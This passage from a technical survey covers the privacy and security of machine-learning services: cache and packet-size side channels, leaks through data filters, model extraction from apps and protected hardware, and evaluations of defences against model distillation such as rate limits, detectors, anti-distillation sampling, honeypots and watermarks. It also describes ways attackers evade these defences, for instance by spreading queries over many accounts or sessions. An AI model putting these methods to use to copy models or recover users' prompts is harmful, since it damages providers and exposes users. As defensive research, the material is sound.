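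Separate caches also waste computation when many customers send the same text, so some researchers have proposed keeping a shared cache and delaying the fast replies until they look slow. Sun and Xiao (2026) show in *Where the Savings Go* that an attacker can still detect whether a text was cached. When a server skips part of the computation for one request, it gets to the requests behind it sooner, even if it holds back the first reply. The attacker can send the text in question with tiny requests of their own before and after it, and watch when those finish. On an idle test server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

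Sun and Xiao then replayed real traffic at up to half the server's capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single attempt returned "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was in the cache than when it wasn't. Random delays helped only when they were many times longer than the time the cache saved.

They also proved a limit on any defence of this kind. If an attacker can tell a match from a miss with an advantage of at most ε, a customer can gain at most on the order of kε from text that k other customers sent. With ε = 0, customers get no faster replies from each other's text, and only the provider benefits from the saved work. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches, which commercial providers already use for each account or organisation.

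### Packet sizes

An eavesdropper on a clinic's Wi-Fi, or at its internet provider, can't read encrypted replies but can see the size of each packet. Chatbots usually send a reply one piece, or token, at a time as the model generates it, and encryption adds a constant amount to the length of each piece. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which the token "Port" travels in a packet of length 95 and "ug" in one of length 93, so subtracting 91 gives the number of letters in each token.

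Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths, so Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to guess a reply's first sentence from its lengths. A second model guessed each later sentence, using the previous guess as context. The guessing was easier because many chatbot replies start with stock phrases, which an attacker can learn by using the service.

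The paper's summary reports that the attack reconstructed 29% of replies accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. Those figures are for the first segment of a reply, roughly one sentence. The results for whole replies were much lower:

| Result on 10,000 GPT-4 replies | First segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic inferred (similarity above 0.5) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Very close in meaning (similarity above 0.9) | 28.9% | 5.5% |
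| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The first sentence often reveals the topic, so the attack was still a serious breach of privacy. But as Cloudflare points out, the eavesdropper has no way to check a guess, and so can't tell a perfect reconstruction from one that is fluent but wrong.

Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to every piece of a reply. Other companies sent several tokens at a time. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective against these measures. Later attacks rely on the overall pattern of sizes and delays instead of the length of each token.

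In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise when someone was asking a chatbot whether money laundering is legal. They used 100 versions of that question and 11,716 unrelated ones, and tested the classifiers on 28 models. Their score combines the share of target conversations found with the share of flagged conversations that were flagged correctly. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the models and 71% on the most resistant one.

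The researchers also projected how the attack would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that the attacker could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms, but the test was too small to establish this. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other conversations, about five out of six flagged conversations would be unrelated to the topic.

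OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. Random padding reduced the score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) concludes that the attack is no longer a practical risk there. The main experiment gives this conclusion some support. The same model had a similar score in it, 93.4%, and an attacker trying to find a tenth of the rare conversations would have been right about only 2% of those flagged.

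*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one. The attacker first uses the same application and stores the conversations together with their traffic. The attacker then looks up stored traffic similar to a victim's and has language models write a prompt and reply that would fit the victim's traffic. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. It probably helps that the attacker already knows the conversation is about medicine or law.

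The choice of model also affects the traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used traffic to identify, with 97.7% accuracy, which of ten models was replying and, with 76.7% accuracy, which of six kinds of prompt it had received. They ran open models on their own server, so these figures don't show how well commercial providers' fixes work.

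Some methods of speeding up a model leak more information. In speculative decoding, the server uses little compute to guess several tokens ahead and the full model checks them, so correct guesses arrive in bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these bursts to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy at a low randomness setting. Some versions take their guesses from a store of the provider's documents, and the attacker could extract confidential text from that store at more than 25 tokens a second.

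### Filters and other parts of the service

A provider may remove duplicates from the training data, block replies that repeat that data, and reject suspicious queries. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that each of these precautions can leak information that the model alone would not.

Suppose the hospital retrains its model on scans that the software firm submits, and deletes every image that has a duplicate. The firm wants to know whether a particular patient's X-ray is in the training data:

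1. It submits a copy of the X-ray with the wrong diagnosis.
2. If the hospital already has the original, the filter deletes both. If not, the copy stays in.
3. After the retraining, the firm queries the model with the X-ray. If the model has not learned the wrong diagnosis, the filter probably deleted the copy, so the original was there.

The attack is harder if the filter keeps one image from each group of duplicates. In that case, the firm can submit many altered copies, each similar to the original but not to the others. For a filter that treats images as duplicates when their similarity is at least 0.9, Debenedetti and colleagues construct copies with a similarity of 0.9 to the original and 0.9² = 0.81 to each other. All the copies survive unless the original is present, in which case the filter treats the whole set as duplicates and keeps only one image.

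This also defeats private training, which limits the effect of each record that reaches the training process. Here the presence of one X-ray determines whether dozens of other images are used in training, so its total effect can be much larger than that limit. However, the firm must be able to influence the training data, which a user with prediction-only access isn't supposed to be able to do.

Attacks on output filters need no such influence. If a service blocks any reply that repeats its training data, a user can check whether a text was in that data by trying to get the model to output it and seeing whether the reply is blocked. This membership inference is almost perfect, and it works even for text the model never memorised, because the filter checks the data itself. An attacker who knows how a text begins can also test possible continuations. Debenedetti and colleagues used the method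 to find the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public language model behind such a filter.

Query filters can reveal what other customers have submitted. A detector such as Blacklight, which compares queries across all accounts, rejects an X-ray that closely resembles an earlier one. The firm can therefore send a patient's X-ray and learn from the rejection that another clinic has already submitted it. The hospital could prevent this by comparing queries only within each account, but an attacker could again avoid detection by using several accounts.

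### Models on the user's own device

If the software firm wants its product to work without an internet connection, the hospital has to put the model on the clinics' computers. The weights are then stored on machines the clinics control, and the hospital relies on encryption and obfuscated code to keep them secret.

App developers have often protected their models badly. Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models didn't protect them at all, and that researchers could still extract the models from 66% of the rest. Together, these two groups make up about 80% of the apps.

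An attacker may not need to decrypt the file, because the app must be able to run its own model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes DeMistify, a tool that finds the code an app uses to call its model and generates a script to run that code. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 top mobile apps. This gives the attacker a working model with no query limit, though not necessarily readable weights. More advanced techniques, such as extracting data from memory or through side channels, often succeeded in the laboratory but failed on real apps.

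A device running a language model can also leak its user's prompts and the model's output. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers prompts and output tokens from physical measurements of the device while the model runs. Most of the useful signal comes from the model's last layer. The experiments used ordinary processors, and the attack may be harder on graphics processors because they run faster and do more at once.

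### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that keeps its memory encrypted and shuts out even the machine's owner. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running, which someone elsewhere can check. A hospital could use this to run its model on a clinic's computer or in a rented data centre. Zhou and colleagues report a performance overhead below 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors.

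Encrypting memory hides its contents but not necessarily which parts of it the program reads. *SparSEEty* (2026) exploits an optimisation that skips the parts of a model that a given token doesn't need. The weights the server reads therefore depend on the text, and an attacker who observes which ones are read can reconstruct the tokens of both prompt and reply with high accuracy. The attack works even when the model runs inside Intel's TDX, a widely used form of protected hardware. Turning off the optimisation would remove this leak but slow the service.

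A similar leak occurs before the model runs, when a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in tables. *OTRO* (2026) shows that the pattern of lookups reveals information about the prompt. Like the leak described in *SparSEEty*, this threatens the user's text more than the provider's weights.

Weights are at greater risk where the protection doesn't cover the whole system. According to *CloakLM* (2026), other customers' virtual machines, other graphics processors on the same network and anyone tapping the connections inside a machine could read weights in some shared data centres. The weights are easy to find because serving software keeps them in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* scatters them around memory to supplement protected hardware.

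Other designs keep only part of the work in the protected area and send the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics processor. In one called Slalom, the protected area adds random numbers R to the input X before sending it out. The graphics processor multiplies by the weights W, and the protected area removes the effect of R:

$$(X + R)W - RW = XW$$

To save time, some designs compute RW, the product of the random mask R and the model's weights W, in advance. But R has to be new for every input. If the protected area uses the same R for two inputs, anyone who sees both masked inputs can subtract one from the other, which cancels R. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in designs that rely on random numbers prepared in advance.

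### Computing on encrypted inputs

Cryptography can hide the X-ray from the hospital and the weights from the firm without any special hardware. One common approach uses homomorphic encryption, which lets somebody calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For one layer of a network, it works like this:

1. The firm encrypts its input x and sends it to the hospital.
2. The hospital multiplies the encrypted input by its weights W, subtracts a random number r, and sends back the result, still encrypted.
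3. The firm decrypts it and gets Wx − r. The hospital keeps r.

If W = 3, x = 4 and r = 5, the firm ends up with 7 and the hospital with 5. The two shares add up to the correct result, 12, but neither party can work that out from its own share. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that a share looks random. A second kind of protocol applies the layer's non-linear function to the two shares and gives each party a new share. After the last layer, the hospital sends its share of the answer to the firm.

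The firm then has the same answer that an ordinary interface would have given, so it can still solve for the weights of a logistic regression, train a surrogate or test whether a patient was in the training data. The hospital is less able to stop this than it would be with an ordinary interface, because it can count queries but can't see that they are random noise or 500 near-copies of one scan.

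Hiding the weights also depends on the firm following the protocol. Many protocols assume that each party does so and merely tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A dishonest firm could change its shares between layers, and the hospital wouldn't notice, because the shares look random anyway. Suppose the last layer computes z = Wh + b, where h is the list of numbers from the layer before. If the firm adds 1 to its share of the j-th number, the answer becomes

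$$z' = W(h + e_j) + b = z + W_j$$

where e_j is a list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and W_j is the j-th column of the weights. Subtracting the normal answer gives W_j exactly. The firm can repeat this for every column and then work backwards to earlier layers. An ordinary user can choose only the input to the first layer, so this is far easier than extracting a deep network through its predictions.

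Muse, a 2021 protocol by Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, withstands dishonest clients. SIMC, a 2022 protocol cited in *Silenzio* (2025), aims to do the same using about as many resources as protocols designed for honest clients. *Fusion* (2022) instead deals with a server that cheats. None of these protocols reduces what a client can learn about the model from correct predictions.

The main obstacle is speed. Zhou and colleagues cite PUMA, the first such system tested on a language model with 7 billion weights. It took about 5 minutes per token, so a letter of 200 tokens would take nearly 17 hours. PUMA also splits the work between three parties and assumes that all of them follow the protocol. Most other tests used models no larger than about the size of BERT. The hospital's X-ray classifier is far smaller, so it is a much more realistic candidate.

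## Which limits on the interface hold against a determined user?

Researchers have yet to show that any limit on the interface reliably stops a user who can open many accounts and send ordinary-looking queries. Some limits make copying the model slower or more expensive. They work better for a provider that knows its customers, like the hospital, than for a company that sells access to anyone with a payment card.

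### Identity checks

An identity check ties an account to a real person or firm. It works only if one party can't easily obtain many identities and each query arrives under the name of whoever wants the answer. Both are reasonable assumptions for the hospital, which might have forty clinics as customers, each under contract.

These limits are much weaker for a public language model. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it described in February 2026. According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers also reached American models through cloud companies, through resellers that automatically hide who the customer is, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

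Stricter checks on new accounts don't help much against a reseller whose own identity is genuine. The provider would have to make resellers check their customers too, or stop selling through them. Stricter checks also burden honest users, who have to hand over documents and wait for approval, and some of them won't have the right paperwork.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send, usually per minute or per day, so a party can send more by using more accounts. If each account can send T queries, a party with K accounts can send K × T. For example, an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 10,000 queries per account can send 10 million queries.

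Lowering the limit mostly hurts honest users. If the provider cuts it to 1,000 queries, the attacker can open another 9,000 accounts and make as many queries as before, while a software firm with one account loses nine-tenths of its allowance.

Providers' query limits vary widely. In spring and summer 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how many queries an outsider could send to their models. They compared the answers with the number of queries that published attacks need, which they took from earlier reviews of 40 papers on model stealing and 11 on black-box evasion.

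| Queries an outsider can send | Practitioners | Model-stealing papers that need this many | Evasion papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 5 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

In 25 of the 40 model-stealing papers, the attack needs between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of practitioners set a limit in that range. Most practitioners who allow queries allow either very few or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 50,000 queries would therefore not work against many real systems, but about one system in six would allow all the queries it needs.

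A limit of under 100 isn't necessarily safe either. A user can recover all 21 weights of the hospital's simplest model, the logistic regression, from 21 precise answers. A sensible provider would set a lower limit for a simpler model, but Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of queries allowed and the size of a model's input, which they used as a rough measure of the model's complexity.

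Most of the participants worked on their own companies' models, so the survey doesn't show what limits the big language-model services set.

### How much does a copier gain from 1,000 queries?

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six methods of copying a language model and ten defences under the same conditions. Earlier papers had each used their own models, data and query budgets, so a method could look good just because its inventors had tested it on an easy case.

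In the comparison of attacks, each attack tried to copy Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using a surrogate that started as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each could send 1,000 queries and saw only the text of the replies. Four of the six attacks took their queries from a shared pool, which was 80% real users' chatbot prompts and 20% questions from public datasets. The researchers measured each surrogate's average accuracy on six standard tests. They also measured how closely its answers to 3,000 other prompts matched the original model's (1 is a perfect match, and 0 is about what two unrelated texts would get), and how much its answers repeated themselves.

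| Attack | Method | Accuracy | Match with the original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Fine-tunes the surrogate on the answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | Takes SeqKD's surrogate and trains it to prefer the original's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | Puts queries into templates and keeps only the extracted answer | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Builds its own queries from three starting questions, templates and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
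| LoRD | Compares pairs of the surrogate's answers with the original's | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Trains a discriminator, as Ye, Dong and colleagues did | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The simplest method did as well as any of the elaborate ones. Model Leeching's surrogate also gained capability without fidelity. It was as accurate as SeqKD's, but its text was nothing like the original model's.

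Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tried four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. More queries didn't reliably produce a better copy. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000, while Model Leeching's fell from 61.7% to 56.3% as the number of queries grew. At 10,000 queries, SeqKD's copy also matched the original less closely, and its output was far more repetitive.

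A copier may still gain from a large budget. The researchers kept each attack's training settings the same for every budget, whereas a real attacker would adjust them. The surrogate was already capable before it saw any of the answers, and the six tests cover general knowledge and reasoning that 1,000 chatbot answers would hardly improve. The commercial campaigns used millions of exchanges and aimed at specific skills, such as coding with tools.

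The small gains also matter for judging the defences, because if training on 10,000 answers barely improves the surrogate's test scores, there is very little measured improvement for a defence to prevent.

### Detecting suspicious traffic

A single extraction query can look like anyone else's, so detectors examine many queries together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare a window of 1,500 incoming queries with past queries from honest users, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

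$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X, X) + \bar{k}(Y, Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X, Y)$$

Here X is the incoming window, Y is a sample of honest queries, and k̄ is the average similarity between a query from one set and a query from the other. Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other. A second honest window then gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. Extraction queries about one subject might have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.25 to the honest ones, which gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3. The detector raises an alarm if the result exceeds 95% of the values that pairs of honest samples produce, so the provider can set it up without examples of attacks.

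Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, mixed in various proportions. They compared it with several older methods, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the honest average. Another, PRADA, checks for unusual patterns in the distances between queries.

| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
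|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

False alarms matter as much as detections, because an honest customer might lose access after each one. A provider that checked 1,000 honest windows a day would get about 3 false alarms from MMD and 142 from the Mahalanobis method.

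The test was fairly easy in one respect, because in many of the combinations all the honest users were doing one narrow task, such as submitting film reviews, while the attacker sent text from Wikipedia. Honest traffic to a general chatbot covers every subject, so extraction queries would stand out less. Even a 5% share of the queries is a lot for one attacker on a popular service. To get a window with that large a share, the provider would first have to group accounts that seem related, for example by payment method or network, and then test each group.

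Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector against an attacker who adapts by choosing queries that resemble honest ones, though only on one film-review task. When the attacker's queries made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the selection method. At 10% and above, the detector still caught every attack. Choosing queries this way also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that an attacker who paraphrases queries or has a larger pool of them might do better.

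The detector also depends on a clean record of honest traffic. When 1% of that record came from the attacker, detection of an attacker with a 5% share of traffic fell from about 60% to 31%. When 10% of the record came from the attacker, the detector raised an alarm on 94% of honest windows and on no windows where the attacker had a 10% share, because it had learned that this mixture was normal. The agencies date the distillation campaigns to at least late 2024, so a provider can't assume that last year's traffic was honest.

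Liu, Zhao and colleagues got much worse results from the same kind of detector. They tested MMD, PRADA and a third detector, SEAT, on 20 batches of 50 queries from each of two attacks, SeqKD and QEDKS. MMD flagged none of the SeqKD batches, and PRADA and SEAT flagged one each. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 QEDKS batches, but PRADA flagged none.

The small batches could be part of the reason, but Liu, Guo and Dong had found that MMD caught nearly all windows of pure attack traffic even with 100 queries per window. The content of the queries probably matters more. QEDKS generates its questions from templates, so they follow a recognisable pattern. SeqKD's queries are mostly prompts that real people typed into a chatbot, so a detector that uses only the text has almost nothing to distinguish them from honest queries. The false-alarm estimates are also very rough, because Liu, Zhao and colleagues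 tested only four honest batches. PRADA's rate of 25% means that it flagged one of them.

### Less detailed or altered answers

The simplest way to make answers less useful to someone trying to copy the model is to leave information out. Some providers already withhold log-probabilities and the model's full reasoning. Honest users lose this information too. A developer who can't read the reasoning, for example, will find mistakes harder to trace.

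Other defences change the text so that it makes poor training material. (Adding noise with a proof of privacy instead aims to protect the training data.) Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three defences that change the text. ADS uses a stand-in surrogate to find tokens that would raise a surrogate's error, then nudges the model towards them. DOGe retrains the model's last layer with a similar aim. Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite the whole answer before the user sees it. In these tests, the original model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B, both from Alibaba. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy after 1,000 queries.

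| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only the ADS defence against QEDKS made much difference. It reduced the accuracy of QEDKS's surrogate by 3.5 points and made the surrogate's answers much less like the original's. ADS slightly improved SODA's surrogate. Most of the other changes are under one point, and the researchers trained with a single random seed, so those changes could easily be chance.

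Altered answers are worse for honest users too, unless the provider alters them only for suspects. Dai and Dong found that an older method of perturbing outputs lowered accuracy for honest users by 2.1%. On one financial test, the method even raised the copy's agreement with the original from 28.4% to 33.7%. Rewriting also prevents users from reading an answer as the model writes it, because the model has to finish the answer before the provider can rewrite it.

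### Making extra accounts less useful

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, found a way to alter what a group of accounts receives without making any single account's answers worse. Their method, LADS, makes use of the randomness with which a language model picks each token. The picks depend on a starting number called the seed, so the same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer. Normally every request gets a fresh seed. LADS chooses it like this:

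1. The provider sorts the query into one of many groups according to its meaning. The grouping is secret.
2. It counts how many queries in that group the account has sent so far, including this one.
3. It computes the seed from the group and the count, using a secret key.
4. The model generates its answer with that seed.

Suppose 1,000 accounts each ask the same question about pneumonia once, in the same words. The count is 1 for each account, so they all get the same seed and the same answer. If one account asks the question 1,000 times, the count goes up each time, and the account gets 1,000 independent answers with the same probabilities as before. Someone with only one account therefore can't tell that the defence is there.

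This addresses the problem with rate limits directly, and the provider doesn't need to know who owns which account. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between prompts, K accounts with T queries each receive only T different answers. A standard result in learning theory limits the gap between a surrogate's error on the data it trained on and its error on new data. That limit normally shrinks in proportion to

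$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

but under LADS it shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With 1,000 accounts, the limit is about 32 (√1000) times larger. An attacker who collects 10 million answers from accounts with 10,000 queries each learns about as much as they could have learned from one account.

Real prompts vary, which weakens the effect. If the attacker's prompts fall into N groups, T becomes NT in the second formula, and differences between prompts in the same group add an extra error. The defence therefore helps most when the attacker has far more accounts than subjects to ask about. It does nothing against an attacker who sends every prompt from one account, so the provider still needs a limit on each account.

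Diao and colleagues tested LADS by training small models on answers from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. They wrote ten versions of every question. Two versions in the same group got the same seed 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in the grouping.

| Test | Surrogate | Before training | Trained on normal answers | Trained on LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
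| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

These effects are much larger than those of the altered answers in the October benchmark, but the surrogates still kept between 56% and 81% of the gains they would otherwise have made. In a separate experiment with image models, the copy was nearly as good as one made without any defence when the grouping was right 70% of the time and 70% of the randomness was shared. When both figures were 90%, the copy was far worse.

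Diao and colleagues discuss attackers who adapt but didn't test any. One evasion they mention looks easy to carry out methodically. The attacker uses a different account for each question and sends all ten versions of that question from it. The count then rises with every version, no two accounts share a seed, and all the answers are independent again. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret grouping, only which of their own questions are alike.

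The honest users harmed by the defence are those who have a good reason to use many accounts. Diao and colleagues give the example of a large academic evaluation, which would get less varied answers than it should, and suggest that providers give such users a way to bypass the defence.

### Honeypots

Dai and Dong designed a defence against attackers who take new questions from terms in earlier answers, as their own active learner does. The provider includes terms in its answers that yield nothing useful when the attacker asks about them.

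The provider builds a network of 1,500 true but useless facts, such as details of obsolete medical theories. It then scores each session for suspicion, based on the length of the queries, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the provider adds a sentence mentioning one of the useless topics to each answer. If the attacker asks about that topic, the reply mentions others. In one test with 200 queries, the defence started at the fifth query, and about 90% of the attacker's queries were about useless topics.

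With 500 queries, the defence lowered the surrogate's agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8% on average across five tests in medicine, finance and law. None of 8,242 harmless questions triggered it, but those questions came from benchmarks, and session length alone raises the score. Dai and Dong also simulated heavy honest users, and 95% of them scored 0.57 or less, just under the threshold of 0.6. A doctor who crossed the threshold would start to see remarks comparing modern treatments to forgotten theories.

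The honeypot was tested against five kinds of evasion. Some backfired. For example, an attacker who discarded answers that seemed irrelevant also lost useful ones and ended up with a worse copy. Splitting the queries over several sessions worked much better, because each new session starts with a low score.

| Sessions for 500 queries | Reduction in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 |
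| 2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 (± 1.4) |

With 20 sessions, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero, and anyone who controls thousands of accounts can easily run that many. The honeypot also has almost no effect on attackers who choose their queries in advance.

### Marks that should survive in a copy

If a provider can't prevent copying, it may at least want to prove that copying took place. One way is to put a watermark in the answers, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice, and hope that a surrogate trained on them picks it up. Zhou and colleagues describe a common design. Before each token, a secret rule based on the preceding text puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a "green list", and the model becomes somewhat more likely to choose a green token. To test a text of T tokens, the provider counts the green ones, G, and computes

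$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With γ = 0.25, an ordinary 200-token text should contain about 50 green tokens. If it contains 80, z = 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance.

To use the mark against a copier, the provider must be able to query the suspected copy, which is possible if the copier sells access or publishes the weights, but not if it keeps the copy for its own use. The mark also has to survive training. Research from 2024, cited by Diao and colleagues, found that it can, even when only a small part of the training data carries it.

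Liu, Zhao and colleagues got less encouraging results for three kinds of mark, which they tested on surrogates from SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA:

- ADFP, a fingerprint designed for distillation, left no detectable trace in the surrogates from SeqKD and SODA, and no meaningful one in QEDKS's.
- GINSEW hides a regular wave in the token probabilities. In every surrogate, the wave was at most about 10⁻²⁰ times as strong as the noise.
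- Radioactivity uses a green list. For SeqKD's surrogate, the probability of getting such a result by chance was 0.32 with the mark and 0.36 without it.

Radioactivity's result for QEDKS is more worrying. The test put the odds of a chance result at about 1 in 40 million for the surrogate trained on marked answers, and at practically the same for one trained on unmarked answers, so it was evidently detecting something other than the mark. A provider with only the first number could accuse somebody in good faith based on a meaningless result.

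The researchers also had attackers paraphrase the marked answers, or translate them into French and back, before training. This weakened some of the signals, but there was little signal to remove, and the rewording damaged the copies, so an attacker would have done better to leave the answers unchanged. With Radioactivity, translation reduced the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%.

A tenth defence, DuFFin, works without marking anything. It compares the suspect model's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the original's and treats a high rate of agreement as a sign of copying. The three copies agreed with the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four models that weren't copies agreed on 28% to 71%, so the test did worse than guessing. The comparison was hard because the model with 71% agreement, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a smaller relative of the original from the same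 developer, but a court would need a test that can tell such a relative from a copy.

Watermarks have little effect on honest users, and some designs leave the probabilities of the answers unchanged. Google's SynthID-Text already runs in a production chatbot. But Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who queries a watermarked service enough can learn to remove the watermark, or to forge it on text the provider's model didn't generate.

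### Defences on live services

Providers use several of these controls at once. Anthropic responded to the campaigns with distillation classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting of accounts, stricter account verification, and changes to its products, API and models. It also shares information with other AI companies. A provider can see payments, network addresses and timing as well as query text, so its detectors may do considerably better than those in the October benchmark.

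The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three measures to American AI companies:

1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts and networks. Signs to watch for include heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large company.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
3. Share information with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers, to reveal campaigns that spread their queries across several of them.

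The third seems the most promising because it deals with the attacker's ability to switch between routes, though companies would have to exchange data about their customers. An honest start-up could also show the signs described in the first on the day it launches a product.

Giving suspected users slightly worse answers is risky when the suspicion is wrong. Unlike a customer who loses access, a customer who gets these answers may never find out, and so may never complain. The method also may not work for long. The agencies report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures.

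There is little public evidence of how well these defences work in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that only 15 of the 50 defences they reviewed (30%) had been tested on a production service, compared with 45 of 70 studies of attacks and measurements (64%). Those figures cover the security of language-model services in general, including prompt injection and privacy. The gap isn't surprising, since anyone with an account can try an attack, but only the provider can install 30 of the 50 defences. The favourable results from 2026 also lack tests on a production service with real users. Dai and Dong put their honeypot in front of a commercial model, but used benchmark questions and simulations in place of honest users. Liu, Guo and Dong replayed stored queries, and Diao and colleagues used models that anyone can download.

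## Can a provider prove a bound on what predictions reveal?

A provider can prove a limit on how much its answers reveal about any one training record. It has to add randomness to the training or to the answers, which usually makes the answers less accurate. If it randomises only the answers, the limit normally holds for a fixed number of queries.

### Differential privacy

Suppose the hospital could build its service twice, once with a particular patient's X-ray in the training data and once without it. Differential privacy requires an observer's chance of seeing any given result to be nearly the same in both cases. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible results,

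$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(S') \in O] + \delta$$

When δ = 0, no observation can multiply the odds that a record was in the data by more than e^ε. Take an attacker who starts out 10% sure that a patient's X-ray was in the training data:

| ε | e^ε | The attacker can become at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9% sure |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% sure |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% sure |

This holds whatever else the attacker knows, even if they have every other record in the dataset.

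The number δ allows for rare failures. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) points out that a procedure can satisfy the definition and still leak, on average, about δn of its n records in full. The hospital therefore needs δ to be much smaller than 1/n.

Nobody can weaken a differential privacy guarantee by processing the result further, as long as they don't go back to the data. The ε values add up across results, so if the hospital publishes B results that each satisfy the definition with ε₀, the whole set satisfies it with Bε₀.

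### Protecting the weights or only the answers

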